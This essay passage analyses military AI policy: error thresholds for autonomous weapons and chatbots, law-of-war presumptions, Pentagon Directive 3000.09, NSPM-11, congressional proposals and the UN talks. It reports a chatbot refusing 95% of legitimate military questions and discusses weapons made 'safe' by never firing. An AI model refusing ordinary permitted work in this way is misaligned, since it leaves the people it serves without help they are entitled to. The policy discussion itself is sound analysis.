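The Intercept asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that this one was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. The government may have released the wrong file by mistake, though the sequence of events looks suspicious. Both sides agree that the Pentagon at least proposed the wording.

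The request was understandable, because a military that pays for a model to help with intelligence and combat has little use for one that refuses 95% of questions like the veterans', as GPT 5.2 did. OpenAI also had good reason to reject a promise in those terms. A supplier could fulfil it most easily with something like chatbot C, which refuses nothing, and a false report about a ship's cargo would not count against it under the clause. A contract could instead set separate limits on how many proper questions the model refuses and how many unsupported answers it gives, and have soldiers and analysts write the test questions for both.

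## Rules on doubt and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy

The law of war limits only one of the two errors an autonomous weapon can make, whereas a contract could limit both of a chatbot's. An army breaks the law if it attacks people it should have treated as civilians, but not if it lets an enemy tank go. The law therefore sets a minimum for the firing threshold but no maximum, so armed forces have to decide for themselves when a weapon is too cautious. The US military's main policy on this is a Pentagon directive, which President Trump ordered the department to update in June 2026.

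### What the law requires in case of doubt

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have joined. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as places of worship, homes and schools. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not.

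These presumptions do not protect everything a weapon might hit by mistake. An unmarked truck near the front may not count as normally civilian. Friendly forces are not civilians, so neither presumption applied to the Tornado or the F/A-18 that Patriots shot down in 2003.

The treaty gives no percentage for how much doubt is too much. If any doubt ruled out an attack, soldiers could almost never attack, because they are almost never certain. A fixed percentage would hold a sniper who can watch a house all day to the same standard as a soldier under fire.

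Some states have therefore said how they read the rule. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that Article 50(1) applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information. It added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve his military situation. France made a similar statement about this duty when it joined in 2001.

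Under these statements, the harm of letting a target go can affect how certain a soldier must be before attacking. Suppose a wrong attack does nine units of harm, and a soldier is 80% sure that a man is an enemy fighter. If the man is walking away and letting him go does one unit of harm, the cost rule from the first section requires 90% certainty, so the soldier should hold fire. If he is closing in on a patrol and letting him go does three units, the threshold falls to 75% and the soldier should shoot. Lawyers do not calculate it this way, but the British and French readings allow both answers. The case for lowering the threshold is weaker for a drone searching alone, because no troops are with it.

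The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Until 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status, and that in doubtful cases commanders could act on the information they had. The July 2023 edition instead requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. It does not specify how strong that indication must be, so two officers could follow the manual and use different thresholds.

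A presumption about doubtful cases also has no effect when nobody is in doubt. Early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school because reportedly outdated data labelled it as a military facility, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Anyone who believed the label had no reason to apply the presumption for schools. The duty to verify is more useful against this kind of mistake because it gives planners a reason to check a label's age even when they feel sure.

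### "Near certainty" in drone strikes

In May 2013 President Obama issued guidance for drone strikes on terrorism suspects outside areas of active hostilities. Officials needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure civilians. The second condition is stricter than the law, which allows some harm to civilians.

The guidance did not define near certainty as a percentage. If it meant 95%, the cost rule implies that a wrong attack is 19 times as bad as a missed target. A threshold that high is easier to justify when officials can watch a suspect for days and strike later, because holding fire may only delay the attack. The standard did not apply to ordinary battlefields, where a missed fighter may shoot back within seconds.

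Officials could also be nearly certain and wrong. In January 2015 an American strike near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border killed two hostages held by al-Qaeda, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. Obama said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had led officials to believe no civilians were there. If the captors kept the hostages out of sight, more of the same surveillance would probably not have revealed them.

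President Trump loosened these rules in 2017, President Biden tightened them in 2022, and Trump loosened them again in 2025. The threshold changed each time, even though the law of war and the drones' cameras stayed the same.

### Turning doubt into a number

Soldiers can apply a word like "substantial" without defining it, but software has to compare its score with a threshold. In 2013, the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher accepted that engineers might program a level of doubt at which a weapon holds fire, but expected it to be very hard to measure doubt reliably and account for the circumstances.

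A number is useful because testers can check whether the weapon follows it, lawyers can object to it before anyone fires, and commanders can change it from one area to another. It also shows the implied ratio between the two harms.

One objection is that a recogniser's score may not be a true probability, as the Air Force's overconfident software showed. Another is that even with accurate scores, a threshold of 95% permits up to five wrong attacks in every hundred. One soldier may face only a handful of such decisions, but an army that copied the setting to thousands of drones could make 10,000 attacks with it, of which up to 500 would be wrong. The real figure should be lower, because most attacks would score above the threshold. An enemy who learned the threshold could also try to keep his vehicles' scores just below it.

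Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, raises a more basic objection in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). He points out that a child crouched by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and that soldiers decide between these by reading behaviour and context. He concludes that "AI computes; it does not judge." His example is strongest against weapons that attack people. A recogniser could identify a crouching child with 99% confidence without providing any information about what the child is doing. Identifying a tank does much more to settle whether to attack, although its crew could be surrendering.

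### What Directive 3000.09 leaves open

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 without adding major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Most of it covers who must check a weapon and what they must check, and its key standards are qualitative.

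| Question | Wording in the directive | Who has to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| How much say must people have? | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Designers, then the senior officials who review the weapon |
| How well must the weapon do in tests? | "sufficient confidence" that it works as anticipated | Testers and reviewers |
| How rare must wrong attacks be? | "acceptable levels" | Reviewers, while an under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability |
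| When must the weapon break off? | When it cannot keep to limits of time, area and other constraints | Commanders and operators, within what the design allows |

The directive is deliberately vague about human judgment. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 version nor the new one makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. It also criticised the change from "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, to "will".

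The directive requires human judgment, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not mean a human in the loop. A commander can satisfy the requirement by assessing an area and deciding to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. Even Pentagon officials describe the requirement in ways that are hard to reconcile with the text. One told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The official may have been describing current practice, which the directive would allow to change.

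Testing must be realistic, with adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. These conditions are harder than those in the search model, where decoys never responded to the munition. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and test again when the software changes. Before fielding, reviewers must confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need training in the weapon's limitations, and its controls must give them clear feedback on its status. These provisions cover much of what the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked, although the word "trust" does not appear in them.

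### Which weapons need senior approval

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers check, among other things, whether the design accounts for risks to non-targets in the way commanders intend. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially.

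The most important of several exemptions covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment rather than people. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot do this kind of work. The exemption makes sense because there may be no time to ask anyone. But crewed aircraft are equipment too, so the exemption can cover weapons that kill aircrew, as Patriots did in 2003. Exempt weapons must still go through ordinary testing and legal review.

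Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt. They include missiles that find their target after launch, if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets will be in view. The Brimstone salvo at Sebha might qualify as semi-autonomous. LOCAAS would not be exempt, because it looked for types of target, and a type does not count as a specific group.

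The boundary is hard to apply when targets move. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for them one by one, because the operator selected the formation but the drones would have to decide which tanks belonged to it. A threshold that was safe against a column of tanks might be too low among scattered vehicles, because more of the objects the drones meet could be something else.

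The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The separate section on testing and the duty to follow the law of war still apply. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about the reviews, so outsiders know little about how they work in practice.

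### When the weapon must stop or ask

The directive requires confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. This resembles referring doubtful targets to a pilot, but doubt about a target's identity does not automatically trigger the requirement. A munition that identifies a tank inside its search area with 70% confidence is still within its limits of time and place. Whether it must stop depends on whether someone set a minimum level of certainty as one of its other constraints.

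If a drone has drifted outside its search area and jamming has cut its link, it cannot get operator input, so it must end the attack. A jammed drone can continue if it has locked on to a vehicle its pilot chose, because the attack may still be what the pilot intended.

### Does failing to attack count as a failure?

The directive's glossary defines a failure as any inability of the system "to perform as intended or designed", which could include flying past a tank it should have attacked. The directive's aim of minimising failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" is narrower, and suggests that only wrong attacks matter.

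In the glossary, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", not achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". So the Pentagon recognises the problem of a weapon that is safe only because it never fires. The munition in the search model came close to being such a weapon under the strictest cap.

The directive still treats the two errors unequally. Several officials have explicit duties to look for the risk of unintended engagements, both before and after fielding. Missed targets are covered only by general words such as "effectiveness" and "mission objectives". Nobody has to report how many valid targets a weapon failed to engage, or ask whether operators have stopped using it. A program manager could meet the requirements on wrong attacks by setting a very strict threshold for firing, and hope that testers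 would accept the resulting effectiveness.

The definition of an unintended engagement also has a gap. It covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". This clearly applies when a weapon targets a bus by itself. But Captain Rogers of the Vincennes meant to hit the aircraft he fired at, and was wrong about what it was. A literal reading might therefore exclude cases where an operator approves a machine's mistaken recommendation, although the Pentagon presumably would not want that reading.

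### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be rigorously tested, reliable, robust and controllable. It does not identify which barriers are unnecessary, so the update could keep the senior review unchanged or remove it.

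The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had not published a revised directive by 5 December, and the 2023 text remains the latest public version. A revised directive could exist without being public. The law requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but the committees need not publish the notice. The memorandum also called for a classified annex.

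Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. In the first of six questions, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, whether from autonomous weapons or from AI systems that recommend targets. He also asked about civilians in countries that host American forces. He warned that a mistaken attack there could lead the host to restrict American bases or flights, and that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into making one.

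That would add to the harm of a wrong attack, which the cost rule can account for with a larger C_wrong. It would also resemble the Air Force's takeover of Patriot's firing authority, because people outside the unit would put the weapon out of use. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June and had not heard from Hegseth's office when NOTUS interviewed him. He did not ask about weapons that fire too rarely.

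### What Congress proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules on 10 June, as part of the annual defence bill. The committee largely supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But its text would put the directive's review process into law, so that a defense secretary could not simply remove it. It would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority.

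The committee's version is more specific than the directive on this point. It would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control. Read strictly, these rules could exclude a munition like LOCAAS, which had no radio link, or require it to carry one. They would also be hard to meet under heavy jamming, when the military case for autonomy is strongest.

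Systems would also have to record their target selection data and logic, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If a weapon saved data on the objects it rejected as well as those it attacked, analysts could estimate how many tanks it had ignored. Otherwise, the records would include wrong attacks but not missed targets. An expendable munition would have to transmit its records before it hit anything.

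Good records also need people to study them, and the Arms Control Association notes that the office due to oversee the testing faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

The House committee wanted the directive to cover AI that helps plan operations or recommend targets, even if a person fires the weapon. The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo shows why this could matter. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender said that such systems need oversight from Congress, but that controls should not constrain AI so much that opportunities are missed. He thought the hard part would be loosening restrictions promptly as the systems improve. A threshold that suits this year's recogniser may be too cautious for next year's, and it would be slow to change if it were written into law.

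### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, which needs authorisation from Congress. The command is meant to deal with a purchasing system that has not kept up with technology, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the targets in a memo of 30 November are to have a nominee to lead the command by 7 January 2027 and to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the authority he already has if Congress does not act.

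The memo's mission statement is about building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and it doesn't specify who will decide how cautious they should be. In principle, caution is easier with cheap and plentiful drones, because taking a second look puts less at risk. The memo also includes plans for career fields in robotics, which could help with a problem Hawley found in Patriot units, where soldiers moved to other jobs before they became expert.

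Britain's rules leave about as much to judgment as the American ones. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024, requires each major part of the ministry to have a senior officer responsible for AI. It implements a 2022 policy that rejects weapons which select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase no more exact than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels". The policy also recognises that there can be a strong ethical case for using AI where it would do demonstrable good, which gives British officials a reason to count the harm of leaving a useful system switched off.

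### The case for fielding weapons sooner

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." They write that Russia is already using autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, and that the United States cannot learn as fast by deliberating. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be out of date within six months.

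Bondar and Mande criticise caution in the sense of slowness to adopt weapons. They neither object to a high firing threshold nor propose a lower one. They want the military to experiment in its own exercises and systematically evaluate how the systems fail. They also want the directive to cover the software that chooses targets and directs drones, much as the House committee does. Faster trials could reveal both errors before anyone depended on the weapon. If a weapon were fielded early without such trials, one friendly-fire incident might keep it out of use for years.

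### Is it enough to make fewer mistakes than people?

Others would accept an autonomous weapon if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Arkin argues for robots on this basis. In a 2018 paper, the US government similarly argued that automatic identification and targeting can make strikes more accurate and less dangerous to civilians.

The standard is harder to apply than it sounds, because it requires comparing two kinds of error. Suppose testers show 100 targets and 100 non-targets to a human crew and to two machines.

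| | Targets attacked | Non-targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Human crew | 80 | 5 |
| Machine A | 85 | 3 |
| Machine B | 50 | 1 |

Machine A makes fewer wrong attacks than the crew and misses fewer targets. Machine B makes four fewer wrong attacks but misses 30 more targets, so it is better only if a wrong attack is more than 7.5 times as bad as a missed target. On the busy road from the first section, with 20 tanks among 2,000 vehicles, B would make about 79 fewer wrong attacks and miss only six more tanks. It would then be better even if a missed tank were 13 times as bad as a wrong attack.

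Comparing a machine with people also requires choosing which people. The captains of Vincennes and Sides saw the same airliner on the same morning and reached opposite conclusions. A machine that beat a tired crew under fire might still do worse than a rested crew with time to check. A crew's mistake usually affects one engagement, while a software flaw can recur in every copy until engineers find it.

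In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, Ramos's snipers and machine gunners reported enemy movement, and radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. By his account, all his information agreed, so a rule about doubtful cases would probably not have stopped him. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have.

But he still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. The Patriot shootdowns count against his view that targets are easy to tell apart in the sky. His own case also shows that a person can combine several sources and still be wrong, though he could tell his commander at once that the decision had been his.

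Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons because it has to depend on them. But he told NOTUS that Congress should write into law the central role of humans in decisions about force.

### The case for a ban, and the UN talks

About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Their concerns include accidents, accountability, and whether machines can distinguish civilians and weigh harm to them. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) adds that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards on its own, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

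Reducing errors would address only some of the objections to autonomous weapons. Gallego argues that taking humans out of the decision makes it easier to kill people and therefore easier to go to war, which could be true even if a weapon never hit the wrong target. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions in the defence bill, says that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that a ban also does harm if it leaves armies with less accurate weapons. The strength of that reply depends on what commanders would use instead.

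The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed rules that are stricter than the American approach but stop short of a total ban. Since 2021 it has urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others by type of target, area, duration and human supervision. The limits on targets and area work much like Brimstone's kill box.

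States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The talks work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that in November 2024 negotiators provisionally agreed to describe these weapons as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it "without intervention by a human user". The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, and the negotiators' mandate ran until a review conference that November. In July, Just Security reported that the main goals were still unmet, partly because governments disagreed about definitions.

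A ban based on the 2024 wording would cover a drone that searches for its own targets. It would probably not cover a Ukrainian drone that finishes a strike on a vehicle its pilot chose, or a system whose operator approves every suggested target without checking it.
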